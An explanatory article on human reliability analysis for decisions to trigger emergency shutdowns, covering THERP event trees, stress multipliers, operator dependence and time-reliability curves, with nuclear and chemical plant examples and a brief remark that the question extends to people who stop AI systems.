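# Human reliability analysis of decisions to trigger emergency shutdowns

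## What a person has to do in an emergency shutdown

Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates how likely people are to fail at tasks on which a system's safety depends. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) describes how it developed around nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and how analysts later applied it to the oil industry, air traffic control and car safety. One such task is the emergency shutdown. Most dangerous plants have a stop mechanism, meaning everything needed to halt the system, and it often includes a person, the human link, who has to notice the trouble and act on it. The human link can fail even when every valve and switch works, and the question of how often it fails now also applies to people whose job is to stop an AI system.

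### Automatic trips, manual trips and overrides

A trip is a rapid shutdown, started automatically or by hand. Reactor operators also call it a scram. The usual method is to push control rods quickly into the reactor core, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) glossary entry *Scram*.

An automatic trip requires no human action. An NRC study of Westinghouse reactors describes a typical arrangement. Four sensors measure the pressure in the cooling circuit. If two of the four read too high, logic circuits signal a pair of circuit breakers to open. Opening either breaker cuts power to the machinery that holds the control rods, so the rods drop into the core and stop the nuclear reaction. This equipment is part of the protective system, a general name for equipment that detects a dangerous state, warns of it, or brings the plant to a safe state.

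In a manual trip, an operator reads the displays and pushes a button to shut down the reactor. The button is usually a backup to an automatic shutdown, but the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Critical Operator Actions* (1998) mentions older plants where an operator has to shut the reactor down after a small leak in a main coolant pipe because no automatic system does it.

Operators at Salem Unit 1, a reactor in New Jersey, had to back up the automatic shutdown system twice in one week. On 25 February 1983, during startup, the water level in a steam generator fell too low and the protective system sent a valid trip signal, but both trip breakers stuck. Operators tripped the reactor with a button in the control room about 30 seconds later, according to the NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), and the button worked because it drove a second release device inside the same breakers. The automatic trip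 had also failed on 22 February, but an operator had pushed the button at almost the same moment as the automatic signal, so nobody could tell which had stopped the reactor. The plant started up again with the breakers still faulty. Its owner discovered the earlier failure only on 26 February, when it rechecked the computer printout after questions from an NRC team. The NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* attributes the fault to wear from improper maintenance.

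Operators can also override some automatic systems. After a trip, a protective system often has to perform other functions, such as pumping in cooling water, and operators can usually stop it. They need to be able to do this because pumps sometimes start unnecessarily, but it also means they can stop pumps that the plant needs. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) recommends in *Early initiation of safety systems* that a design stay within safe limits for roughly the first 30 minutes without relying on operators to start, adjust or switch off a safety system.

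A spurious trip is a shutdown that happens when there is no danger. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, give the example of an operator who trips the reactor by sitting on the edge of the control panel. The Westinghouse analysts treated a breaker that opens by itself as having failed safe, and they left such events out when they estimated how often the system fails to trip. The people who run the plant have more reason to care about spurious trips. Swain and Guttmann also describe staff who deliberately loosened the settings at which equipment responds, because management had punished them harshly for shutdowns that turned out to be unnecessary.

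### The five steps

Suppose a high-pressure alarm sounds for a vessel at a chemical plant during the night shift. The operator first has to notice the alarm, which is easy if it is the only one and much harder if it is the fortieth that hour. Next, the operator has to work out whether the pressure is really rising or a sensor has failed, as one did last month. The operator then has to decide whether to shut down, knowing that this will spoil the batch and that the pressure might come down by itself. If the decision is to shut down, the operator has to find the right button and press it before the vessel reaches its limit. Finally, the operator has to leave the protection running. The shutdown opens a vent and starts the cooling, and both must continue until the vessel is safe, even if the gauge looks normal after five minutes.

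The first four steps (notice, understand, decide, act) follow a scheme that the nuclear industry already uses. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, one of the newer HRA methods, divides a human action into detection, understanding, decisionmaking, action execution and coordination between teams. In a review of psychology research for the NRC, Joe, Le Blanc, Morrow and others give nearly the same list, with teamwork as the last item. Coordination can go wrong at any step, so the chain doesn't include it as a separate one.

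The crew also has to leave the protection running. A crew can carry out a shutdown correctly and then undo it, as happened at Three Mile Island in 1979, when operators switched off cooling pumps that had started automatically. Switching off protection is a different kind of failure from the other four and is harder to analyse.

### Errors and their probabilities

The word "error" has a narrower meaning in HRA than in ordinary speech. Swain and Guttmann define it as an action outside the limits that the system can tolerate, with no blame attached. If maintenance workers skip a written procedure, the analyst first asks why, and Swain and Guttmann report that the procedure is nearly always inconvenient to use. An action can also be an error without having a bad outcome. Spilling coffee on the floor instead of the control panel still counts, because the next spill may land on the panel.

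An error of omission is not doing something the situation required, such as pushing the shutdown button. An error of commission is doing something that makes matters worse, such as turning off a protective system the plant still needs. Swain and Guttmann divide errors of commission into doing a step wrongly, doing it out of order, doing it too early or too late, and adding a step that nobody should have taken, which they call an extraneous act.

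In a shutdown, a failure at one of the first four steps usually ends as an omission: the trip doesn't happen. A failure at the fifth is an extraneous act, and Swain and Guttmann call such acts "the weak link in human reliability analysis". An analyst can list the things an operator is supposed to do, since there are procedures for that. Nobody can list in advance everything an operator might do instead. Perhaps for this reason, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency found that analyses of accidents generally covered only the actions that the accident called for, and seldom the harmful ones that it didn't. The same report reproduces a breakdown of human errors in 51 events at nuclear plants:

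| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Mixing up two actions or two components | 47% |
| Omitting an action | 31% |
| Inappropriate action that nobody had asked for | 22% |

Fifty-one events is a small set, and the share of past errors in a category doesn't give the probability of any particular error. Still, leaving out a category that makes up a fifth of the record is hard to defend. However, uncalled-for actions sometimes help. At the German plant Obrigheim in 1972, coolant was escaping through an open drain valve. Automatic water injection would have been enough, but the staff bypassed a switch on the valve, closed the valve and stopped the leak.

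The basic quantity in HRA is the human error probability (HEP), the chance that a person or crew fails a defined task when the task is called for. Where records exist, it is a simple fraction:

$$\text{HEP} = \frac{\text{number of errors of a given type}}{\text{number of opportunities for that error}}$$

If crews miss a certain alarm 4 times in 2,000, the human error probability (HEP) for responding to it is 0.002. Boring gives an ordinary range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 for skilled actions, with extremes from 1 in 100,000 to certain failure.

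The denominator, the number of opportunities, is small because real emergencies are rare. This is a problem even for equipment. Westinghouse reactors had 1,845 unplanned trips between 1984 and 1995, and the trip system as a whole never failed. That record can't show that the chance of failure is zero. The NRC analysts used a standard statistical method that in effect treats no failures as half a failure, and got about 1 in 3,700, with a wide margin of uncertainty. They thought this too pessimistic, so they estimated the failure chances of individual breakers, relays and circuit cards, for which they had far more data, and combined those to get about 1 in 45,000.

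In human reliability analysis (HRA), the analyst breaks a rare task into smaller ones that have been observed often enough to provide error counts, then combines the results. Where there are no counts, the analyst relies on expert judgement. Swain and Guttmann use the term human error probability (HEP) for both kinds of estimate, so an HEP of 0.003 in a safety assessment may be based on thousands of observations or on an expert's opinion.

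### Why the person needs a number as well

Suppose a shutdown needs an alarm, an operator and a valve, and all of them must work. If they fail independently of one another, the chance that the shutdown fails is 1 minus the product of their chances of success:

$$P(\text{failure}) = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

where each *p* is the failure chance of one part. Say the alarm fails once in 10,000 demands, the valve once in 1,000 and the operator once in 100. The shutdown then fails 1.11% of the time, and nearly all of that is the operator. Buying a valve that is ten times better brings the figure down only to 1.02%. Halving the operator's error probability brings it to 0.61%. An assessment with numbers for the alarm and the valve, and nothing for the operator, would put the chance of failure at about 0.11%, a tenth of the true figure, and would send the money to the wrong place.

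The same arithmetic applies to the operator's part of the shutdown. An operator who gets each of the five steps right 99% of the time fails to complete the sequence 4.9% of the time. If one step, say the decision to stop, succeeds only 90% of the time, the failure rate rises to 13.5%, and better training on the other four steps can't bring that below 10%.

Swain (1963), in *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis*, applied this rule to the components of a single action, even the print on a label, estimating the action's error rate as 1 minus the product of the components' probabilities of success. Based on figures in the data bank Swain used, a label of one or two words in large, clear print adds about 5 errors per 10,000 readings, while a small, possibly ambiguous label of six to eleven words adds about 24.

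Where the person is a backup, the shutdown fails only if the machine and the person both fail, so their failure chances multiply if their failures are fully independent. An operator who failed once in 100 times would then reduce the chance of a failed shutdown from 1 in 45,000 to 1 in 4.5 million. Real plants gain much less than this. In the NRC's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary*, counting the operator's manual trip lowers the failure probability by 75%, from about 1 in 45,000 to about 1 in 180,000. The manual trip helps mainly because its signal bypasses two circuit cards whose joint failure is the largest single threat to the automatic trip. It can't open a jammed breaker or free a stuck rod, and those two causes account for about half of the remaining risk. The value of a human backup depends heavily on how much equipment the person and the machine share.

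### Where the methods came from

HRA began with nuclear weapons. By Swain's account, Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, was estimating the effect of human errors on a weapon system about ten years before the 1963 monograph. Swain considered the procedure basically the usual reliability study, applied to people instead of hardware. In 1962 Swain presented an early version of the first formal method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), at a Human Factors Society symposium. Through the 1960s the Sandia group collected error data, mostly for weapons assembly. In 1969, Boring writes, Swain discussed using THERP for nuclear power with Jens Rasmussen of the Danish laboratory Risø, and in 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, a large American assessment of the risk of reactor accidents, used the method. After the Three Mile Island accident, a refined version of THERP, published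 in final form in 1983, became a cornerstone of the NRC's safety work, and the nuclear industry in other countries also adopted HRA.

Many more methods followed. In *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, a survey for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, Bell and Holroyd (2009) found 72 candidate tools and judged 17 of them potentially useful. They sort these into a first generation, which includes THERP and the quicker Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART); a second generation, from the 1990s onward, which tries to account for context and errors of commission; a third, which reworks first-generation tools; and a separate family that relies on structured expert judgement. The categories vary between authors. Boring reserves "third generation" for computer simulations of operators, and also mentions time-reliability methods, which consider only the time available.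 Of the better-known second-generation methods, Bell and Holroyd could name only one in regular use, at the French utility EDF, which had developed it. THERP was still the most widely used method when Boring wrote in 2012, and most of the newer ones reuse parts of it.

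## How THERP calculates the chance of failure

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) splits a task into small steps, gives each step an error probability from a published table, adjusts those probabilities for the conditions, and adds up the probabilities of all the ways the task can fail. The tables are in Swain and Guttmann's handbook. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) explains how to use them. The procedure has twelve activities, starting with a visit to the plant and ending with a report to the engineers who assess the equipment. Analysts usually go through the list more than once because they keep learning about the plant.

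Most of this section uses a chemical plant example from a 1990 guide for plant managers by Lorenzo, who took the probabilities from the final version of the handbook. A unit has four propane condensers, in which cooling water at 75 pounds per square inch flows through tubes surrounded by propane at 400. About once every three years, a tube fails and propane gets into the cooling water. An operator then has to shut that condenser down by hand, closing two propane valves and then two water valves. If the operator closes the water valves first, pressure builds up on the water side, which can take only 125 pounds per square inch, and the condenser ruptures.

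In Lorenzo's scenario, a propane cloud seems to be drifting towards the control room. The control room operator has told an experienced field operator to isolate the condenser quickly, so that the rest of the unit can keep running. The field operator has already found the right condenser. If a valve sticks, the crew has to shut down the whole unit, because there is no time to fetch tools.

### From the task to an event tree

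The first major step is task analysis, in which the analyst lists what the person has to do, usually following the written procedure, and notes what could go wrong at each step. In *P-203*, a training course for the NRC, Boring and Gertman (2016) say that THERP calls for a team with mixed backgrounds to visit the site, walk through the task and watch crews in a simulator. The work is slow, and Bell and Swain want a human factors specialist to do it. In the mid-1980s Swain produced a shorter version, called ASEP, that risk analysts could use without much specialist help. It uses a basic error probability of 0.03 in place of THERP's wide range of values, and its results tend to be somewhat pessimistic.

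The analyst then draws the steps as an event tree. At each step the tree splits into success on the left and failure on the right. A capital letter stands for the probability of failure and the same letter in lower case for the probability of success, so if *A* is 0.05, *a* is 0.95. Any route from the top of the tree to a bad outcome is a failure path, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along it.

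The condenser tree contains three human errors:

- **A:** the operator doesn't close the propane valves first.
- **B:** a propane valve sticks open and the operator doesn't notice.
- **C:** the operator notices the stuck valve but closes the water valves anyway, hoping to stop the leak.

Error C is closest to a shutdown decision. The operator knows that the isolation has failed but tries something else when they should shut down the unit.

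The tree is useful even without numbers. Errors B and C can happen only if a valve sticks, so error A is the main problem. A manager could stop the analysis there, train operators on the order of the valves and maintain the valves better. Swain and Guttmann say a second purpose of the handbook is to help people recognise equipment, procedures and plant policies that are likely to cause errors.

### Base probabilities and where they came from

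For each error in the tree, the analyst finds the closest match in the handbook's 27 tables and uses the figure given there as the nominal human error probability (HEP). The nominal HEP is 0.01 for error A, because it involves a well-practised task that the operator does from memory, and 0.005 for error B. The handbook also gives a probability of 0.001 for a valve sticking.

Bell and Swain list the ordinary conditions that these figures assume: the plant is running normally, nobody is under unusual stress or wearing protective clothing, management controls are about average for the industry, the staff are qualified and have at least six months in the job, and the control room is reasonably comfortable. Several of these assumptions can be wrong in an emergency, so the later adjustments matter a lot.

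Each nominal HEP has an error factor, which describes its uncertainty. Multiplying the HEP by the error factor gives the upper bound, and dividing by it gives the lower bound. An HEP of 0.01 with an error factor of 5 therefore has bounds of 0.002 and 0.05. The bounds are meant to be the 5th and 95th percentiles of the HEPs that the same action would have across all situations. Bell and Swain warn against reading them as statistical confidence limits, because they rest on judgement.

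The nominal value is the median of a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of high probabilities. This means that the average is higher than the figure in the table:

$$\text{mean} = \text{median} \times \exp\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\ln \text{EF}}{1.645}\right)^2\right]$$

Here EF is the error factor, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations between the median and the 95th percentile. With an error factor of 3, the mean is 25% above the median. With an error factor of 10, the mean is 2.7 times the median, so an analyst who uses the tables' median values in a calculation that needs means can understate the risk considerably.

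In their 1980 draft, Swain and Guttmann list the sources of THERP's error probabilities as nuclear plants, plant simulators, process industries, industrial and military data, field studies, experiments with artificial tasks, and expert opinion. There were few records of errors in nuclear plants, so most of the values are extrapolated from similar tasks elsewhere. Bell and Swain defend this by arguing that a task in another industry may involve the same cues, interpretations and responses. That seems reasonable for turning a valve or reading a dial, but the argument is weaker for decisions. Bell and Swain concede that there was relatively little information on errors of interpretation or decision-making.

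The handbook doesn't explain the source of each number in detail, so it is hard to say what share came from expert judgement. Most of the values were extrapolated, which always involved some judgement, and so did setting all the uncertainty bounds. Bell and Swain told analysts to use better data wherever they could find them, and expected simulator exercises to reduce the guesswork. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since assembled a much larger collection of data from operating experience and from studies inside and outside the nuclear industry, but to support a newer method, IDHEAS-ECA.

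### Adjusting for stress and other conditions

A performance shaping factor is a condition such as stress, training or display quality that raises or lowers a human error probability (HEP). The handbook discusses many, including working hours, staffing, labels and the wording of procedures. But for the main adjustment, the analyst considers only stress, the type of task and the person's experience, and multiplies the nominal HEP by a number between 1 and 10. Swain and Guttmann distinguish four levels of stress, and people perform best at the second lowest. At the lowest level they make more errors, because people with too little to do stop paying attention.

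The field operator at the condenser is experienced but in danger, so the multiplier for a step-by-step task is 5. Error A rises from 0.01 to 0.05 and error B from 0.005 to 0.025. The probability that the valve sticks doesn't change. Error C is a decision in a changing and threatening situation, for which the handbook gives a probability of 0.25 instead of a multiplier.

Other methods consider anywhere from one factor to 50, according to Boring. The NRC's SPAR-H method, a simplified descendant of THERP, has eight. The analyst starts from 0.01 for diagnosing a problem or 0.001 for carrying out an action, and multiplies by a number for each factor. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, an earlier version of the NRC course, reproduce the worksheets. These are some of the multipliers for diagnosis:

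| Factor | Worst condition | Best condition |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 5 (extreme) | 1 (normal) |
| Complexity | 5 (highly complex) | 0.1 (obvious) |
| Experience and training | 10 (low) | 0.5 (high) |
| Procedures | 50 (none available) | 0.5 (based on symptoms) |
| Displays and controls | 50 (missing or misleading) | 0.5 (good) |
| Work processes | 2 (poor) | 0.8 (good) |

By these figures, a misleading display raises the error probability ten times as much as extreme stress does. This is useful because a plant can replace a display much more easily than it can keep operators calm in an emergency.

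Multiplying can give impossible answers. An inexperienced operator under extreme stress with a highly complex problem has a combined multiplier of 10 × 5 × 5 = 250, which would turn 0.01 into 2.5. When three or more factors are unfavourable, SPAR-H uses a correction, where *N* is the starting probability and *M* the combined multiplier:

$$\text{HEP} = \frac{N M}{N(M-1)+1}$$

This gives 0.72. The correction keeps the result below 1 but doesn't solve the problem of overlap. A novice with a complex problem is probably stressed partly because of inexperience, and the calculation counts both the stress and the inexperience.

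### Adding up the failure paths

The condenser tree has five failure paths because either of the two propane valves can stick, and each stuck valve can then lead to error B or error C.

| Failure path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Operator doesn't close propane valves first | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Inlet valve sticks, operator doesn't notice | 0.95 × 0.001 × 0.025 | 0.00002 |
| Inlet valve sticks, operator notices but closes water valves | 0.95 × 0.001 × 0.975 × 0.25 | 0.00023 |
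| Outlet valve sticks, operator doesn't notice | 0.95 × 0.999 × 0.001 × 0.025 | 0.00002 |
| Outlet valve sticks, operator notices but closes water valves | 0.95 × 0.999 × 0.001 × 0.975 × 0.25 | 0.00023 |

The total probability of failure is 0.0505, which Lorenzo rounds to 0.05. If a tube fails once every three years, a botched isolation would rupture a condenser about once in 60 years. The manager can compare that figure with the cost of a relief device or more training.

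In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes one value and recalculates. If an operator who found a stuck valve always closed the water valves, error C would have a probability of 1, but the total would rise only to 0.052. The handbook's figure for the decision could be badly wrong and the answer would hardly change, because the decision so rarely comes up. In an emergency where someone has to decide every time, a value of 0.25 would probably outweigh everything else in the tree.

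### A second person, and how much they help

The calculation so far assumes that the field operator works alone. In THERP, a recovery factor is anything that stops an error from having its bad effect, such as an alarm, a routine inspection or a colleague who checks the work. In the event tree, it is a dashed line from a failure back to the success path. The probability of an uncorrected error is the probability of the error multiplied by the probability that the recovery fails.

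Suppose the plant sends a second operator to watch the order of the valves, and this person would also miss the mistake 5% of the time. If the two operators' errors were independent, both would fail 0.25% of the time, and a rupture would happen about once in 1,000 years. The real risk is much higher because the two have had the same training and face the same danger, and the second may well trust the first.

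Dependence is the degree to which one person's or one step's failure makes the next failure more likely. Boring and Gertman describe direct dependence, where the first outcome affects the second, as when a mistake makes an operator so anxious that the next step goes wrong too. A mistake can also make the next one less likely, since it may set off a signal that makes the operator more careful. Indirect dependence comes from an outside condition that changes how people work together. In their example, operators under stress leave decisions to the shift supervisor, which they wouldn't normally do. If stress only makes everyone more error-prone, the analyst accounts for it with the stress multiplier and does not treat it as dependence.

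THERP has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the probability that the second person or step fails if the first has failed. *N* is the probability that the second would fail without any dependence. In the last two columns, *N* is 0.01, and the first person also fails 1% of the time.

| Dependence | Formula | Second fails after first has failed | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
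| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Under high dependence, a checker who would miss one error in 100 when working independently misses about half of them once the first person has failed. One way to read the formula is that the checker goes along with the mistake half the time and judges independently the rest of the time. The checker goes along one time in seven under moderate dependence and one time in twenty under low dependence.

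Finding a better checker barely helps if dependence stays high. Cutting *N* from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the checker's failure rate only from 50.5% to 50.05%. Keeping *N* at 0.01 and reducing dependence from high to low cuts the rate to 6%. In practice, low dependence might mean using a checker from another crew who comes later and reads a different instrument.

At the condenser, a second operator with high dependence on the first would miss the mistake 52.5% of the time. Ruptures would then occur about once in 110 years, which is less often than once in 60 years but still far more often than once in 1,000 years.

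Analysts choose the level of dependence largely by judgement, and their choice can affect the result more than any value in the tables. In the SPAR-H worksheets, the level depends on whether the crew is the same, whether the actions are close in time and in the same place, and whether there are new cues. If the same crew acts in the same place in quick succession, dependence is complete. By that rule, the second operator at the condenser does not reduce the chance of failure. Yet Kelly and Boring also include a THERP exercise in which a supervisor reads out a procedure and a reactor operator carries it out. That exercise uses only moderate dependence, although the two are in the same crew. For an *N* of 0.05, moderate dependence gives a failure probability of 0.19 and complete dependence gives 1.

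THERP considers dependence only between the steps of a single task, whereas later methods also consider it between separate failures in an accident. A newer method from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission identifies which factors raise the probability of each later failure, so a reviewer can at least see why a number was chosen and dispute the reasoning.

### An offshore emergency shutdown

Barry Kirwan, a specialist in human reliability, published an event tree in 1990 for an offshore emergency shutdown that goes only partly right. Three people take part, and the tree has eight steps:

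1. The control room operator starts the shutdown within 20 minutes.
2. If the operator doesn't, the supervisor starts it within the same 20 minutes.
3. The operator notices within two hours that the shutdown was only partial.
4. If the operator doesn't notice, the supervisor does.
5. The control room operator directs an outside operator to the correct equipment room.
6. The outside operator finds the device that failed to move its valve, and reports back.
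7. The control room operator works out which valves need moving by hand and tells the outside operator.
8. The outside operator moves them within the same two hours.

Steps 2 and 4 are recoveries for steps 1 and 3. Steps 5 to 8 have no backup. If *h* with a number is the failure probability of each step, the whole response fails with probability

$$P = h_1h_2 + (1-h_1h_2)\,h_3h_4 + (1-h_1h_2)(1-h_3h_4)\left[1-(1-h_5)(1-h_6)(1-h_7)(1-h_8)\right]$$

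The first term is the chance that nobody starts the shutdown. The second is the chance that somebody starts it but nobody notices that it was partial. The third covers a failure at any of the last four steps. (The formulas printed with the tree leave out cases where the supervisor rescues step 3 and a later step then fails, but this makes very little difference.)

If each step is given an illustrative 0.01 chance of failure and everyone's errors are independent, the response fails 4.0% of the time, almost always at one of the four steps without a backup. Only about 1 failure in 400 happens because nobody starts the shutdown. With high dependence between the operator and the supervisor, the total rises to 4.9%, and about 1 failure in 10 happens because nobody starts the shutdown. The total changes little, but a reader of the first analysis would have thought that the decision to shut down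 posed almost no problem.

The chance of failure is higher if starting the shutdown is a decision under threat rather than a routine action. The handbook's failure probability for such a decision is 0.25. With high dependence, the supervisor then fails 62.5% of the time after the operator has failed, so nobody starts the shutdown in 16% of cases, and the response as a whole fails 19% of the time. The decision now contributes more to the chance of failure than all the later steps combined.

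### Is a person like a component?

The oldest complaint about THERP is that it treats a person like a valve, with a failure rate for each operation. The 1980 draft of the handbook has a section called "The Human as a System Component". Boring and Gertman illustrate the problem with the first movement of Mozart's piano concerto K. 453, which has 3,996 critical keystrokes. At THERP's error rates for routine operations, 0.003 to 0.01, a concert pianist would be expected to play between 12 and 40 wrong notes at every performance, too many to sustain a career.

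Critics of splitting tasks into steps argue that operators pursue a goal and keep comparing what happens with what they expected, so an operator who has understood the situation will seldom leave out a simple step. On this view, analysts should spend more effort on assessing whether the operator has understood. The case for splitting is mostly practical. Splitting lets analysts use data from other tasks and helps them see where an error could be caught and where one failure might lead to another. Both arguments seem partly right, and how much each matters depends on the task. THERP's step-by-step description fits closing four unlabelled valves in the right order much better than it fits deciding whether to close them.

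Deliberate decisions are the more serious gap for emergency shutdowns. Most of the tables cover actions that follow a rule or a procedure. Diagnosis has a separate curve based on the time available, described in the next section. Bell and Swain do recognise that people depart from procedures on purpose. They exclude sabotage and assume that the employee means well and believes that another method is safer, cheaper or more efficient, or that the step is unnecessary. The handbook also gives figures for how often people don't use written procedures. However, these departures from procedure are a different kind of choice from a supervisor's decision to delay a shutdown because the alarm is doubtful and stopping is expensive, or a crew's decision to override a protective system.

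Boring replies that THERP doesn't exclude thinking, context or errors of commission. The handbook discusses all of them, and newer methods grew out of those discussions.

This is a fair defence of the handbook but a less convincing one of the calculation, since a discussion of context doesn't give the analyst a number. THERP gives an experienced operator making a decision under threat a 0.25 chance of failure, whether a shutdown would halt production for an hour or a month. American nuclear plants seem to have settled on a compromise. The Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body, distributes an HRA software package that uses THERP only for carrying out actions. It uses other methods for whether the crew notices the problem and responds to it.

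## How the time available changes the odds

Each step in THERP's event tree either succeeds or fails, regardless of how long it takes. In an emergency the right response can come too late, so analysts also estimate how long crews take to respond and count a late response as a failure. A time-reliability curve gives the chance that a crew has not yet responded after a given time. It starts at 1, before any crew has had time to respond, and falls as time passes.

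To use the curve, the analyst first has to work out how much time the crew really has. The time window runs from the first clear sign of danger to the moment when stopping no longer helps. Part of it goes on carrying out the action, and only the rest is available for noticing, understanding and deciding:

$$T_w = T_{sw} - T_m$$

Here *T<sub>sw</sub>* is the whole time window, *T<sub>m</sub>* is the time needed to carry out the action and *T<sub>w</sub>* is the time available for the response. The crew fails if its response time is longer than *T<sub>w</sub>*.

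Analysts can easily start counting the available time too early. Dawson (2007) points out in *Evaluation of Human Error Probabilities for Post-Initiating Events* that a computer model of the plant may measure time from the start of the accident, while the crew's response time starts only when an alarm sounds or a reading passes some value. Suppose a vessel will be damaged 20 minutes after a pump fails, the alarm sounds 6 minutes after the failure, and the shutdown takes 4 minutes to carry out. The crew then has 10 minutes to decide, half the time shown by the model.

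### THERP's diagnosis curve

The final version of Swain and Guttmann's handbook gives these probabilities that a control room crew has not correctly diagnosed a single abnormal event:

| Minutes after the signal | Screening value | Nominal value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 60 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

The screening values are deliberately pessimistic. An analyst first uses them to find which actions matter to the overall risk, then examines those actions more closely using the nominal values. If a second abnormal event follows the first, the model allows the crew ten more minutes to diagnose it.

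The figures are for the whole crew, so an analyst who multiplies them by another factor for a second operator in the same room counts that operator twice. The time in these figures runs from a compelling signal, usually a pattern of alarms that nobody could overlook. If the first sign is one odd reading on a back panel, that time has not yet started, and the chance that nobody sees the reading needs a separate estimate.

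The probabilities fall in neat powers of ten because they came from judgement. Boring, Shirley and colleagues (2014), in *Simulation and Non-Simulation Based Human Reliability Analysis Approaches*, report that the timing rests entirely on expert consensus, not data, and repeat an earlier description of it as "highly speculative". Weston, Whitehead and Graves (1987), in *Recovery Actions in PRA for the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program*, also trace the curve mainly to expert opinion. They mention rules for adjusting it to a particular plant's conditions, whereas Boring and colleagues say it ignores factors such as the operators' expertise.

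The curve seems to overstate the chance of failure on familiar tasks when time is short. At Salem, operators pushed the trip button about 30 seconds after the automatic trip failed, when the table still lists failure as certain. They had a clear trip signal and a practised response to it, so they had little to diagnose. THERP's diagnosis curve is meant for cases where the crew has to work out what is happening. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) software includes a separate model for responses to alarms.

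### From judgement to simulator measurements

The Human Cognitive Reliability (HCR) model, which EPRI introduced in 1984, has three curves instead of THERP's one. The analyst chooses a curve according to whether the action is skill-based (a practised routine), rule-based (following a procedure) or knowledge-based (working out something unfamiliar). The analyst also adjusts the estimated response time for the crew's experience, its stress and the quality of the displays and controls. The model covers the whole response, whereas THERP's curve covers only diagnosis.

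It still depends on someone correctly judging what kind of task the crew faces. Weston and colleagues, working at Sandia for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, tested a similar idea with crews from the LaSalle nuclear plant in Illinois. They asked instructors and operators to rate how hard various problems would be to recognise and to evaluate, planning to draw a separate curve for each combination of ratings. But the ratings had little or no relation to the times crews took in a simulator, and they weren't even consistent with each other. Weston and colleagues regarded this as a problem for every method that relies mainly on judgement, which seems right, since the people doing the rating knew the plant and its crews well.

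They dropped the ratings and grouped actions by what the crew had to do. One group, for example, was starting a system by hand before it would have started automatically. They pooled the times within a group only if statistical tests supported it, and produced ten curves, each with time measured from a compelling cue. The curves were based on measurements, but only from one plant.

EPRI carried out a larger set of simulator studies in the 1980s, the Operator Reliability Experiments, to test and improve the HCR model. They covered eight plants, with several crews at each, and 30 different accident scenarios. The division into skill, rule and knowledge didn't hold up. EPRI replaced it with a classification based on how the cue relates to the response, and the new version of the model is called HCR/ORE. It applies to three kinds of response:

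- The crew responds to an alarm or a changed reading.
- The crew sees a first cue, then waits until a reading passes a set value before acting.
- The crew sees a first cue and has to act before a reading reaches a critical value.

The model doesn't cover a step in the middle of a procedure, or continuous control such as keeping a water level steady.

The experiments also showed that a lognormal distribution fits the response times reasonably well. Most crews are fairly close to the median and a few take much longer. The chance of no response in time is

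$$P = 1 - \Phi\left[\frac{\ln(T_w/T_{1/2})}{\sigma}\right]$$

where *T*<sub>½</sub> is the median response time, *σ* is the spread of the logarithms of the response times, and *Φ* is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point.

If the median response time is 5 minutes and *σ* is 0.7, about two thirds of crews take between 2.5 and 10 minutes to respond. With 10 minutes available, the ratio of available time to median time is 2. Its natural logarithm is 0.693, and dividing by 0.7 gives 0.99. About 16% of a bell curve lies above that point, so the probability that the crew fails to respond in time is 0.16. With 20 minutes, it is 0.024. In the earlier example of the overheating vessel, an analyst who used the computer model's 20 minutes would understate the risk nearly sevenfold.

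This covers only the failure to start the right action. If *P<sub>E</sub>* is the chance of a mistake in carrying it out, which EPRI's software takes from THERP, the total is

$$\text{HEP} = P + (1-P)\,P_E$$

With 20 minutes available and a *P<sub>E</sub>* of 0.01, the total is 0.034.

### How good the inputs are

The formula is simple, but its inputs are often weak. The spread generally comes from the experiments. The median should come from the plant itself, ideally from its simulator and otherwise from asking operators and trainers. Dawson notes that they may have a poor grasp of how long the more complicated actions take. The analyst can instead ask at what readings they would act, such as between two tank temperatures, use the computer model to convert those readings into times, and take the middle of the range.

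A small error in the estimated median has a large effect on the failure probability. If the crew's true median time in the example is 8 minutes instead of 5, the probability of failure with 20 minutes available roughly quadruples, from 0.024 to 0.095.

The time available is uncertain too, because accidents don't all develop at the same speed. If it also follows a lognormal distribution, with a median of 20 minutes and a spread of 0.5, and is independent of the crew's speed, the combined spread is the square root of the sum of the two squared spreads, or 0.86. The failure probability is then 0.054, more than twice the figure for a fixed 20 minutes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission included a model of uncertainty in time when it developed IDHEAS.

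### When the window is too short

Half of all crews have not yet responded at the median response time, so failure is more likely than success when less time than that is available. With a median of 5 minutes, the formula gives a failure probability of 0.77 if 3 minutes are available and 0.99 if only 1 minute is. If carrying out the action takes longer than the total time available, failure is certain.

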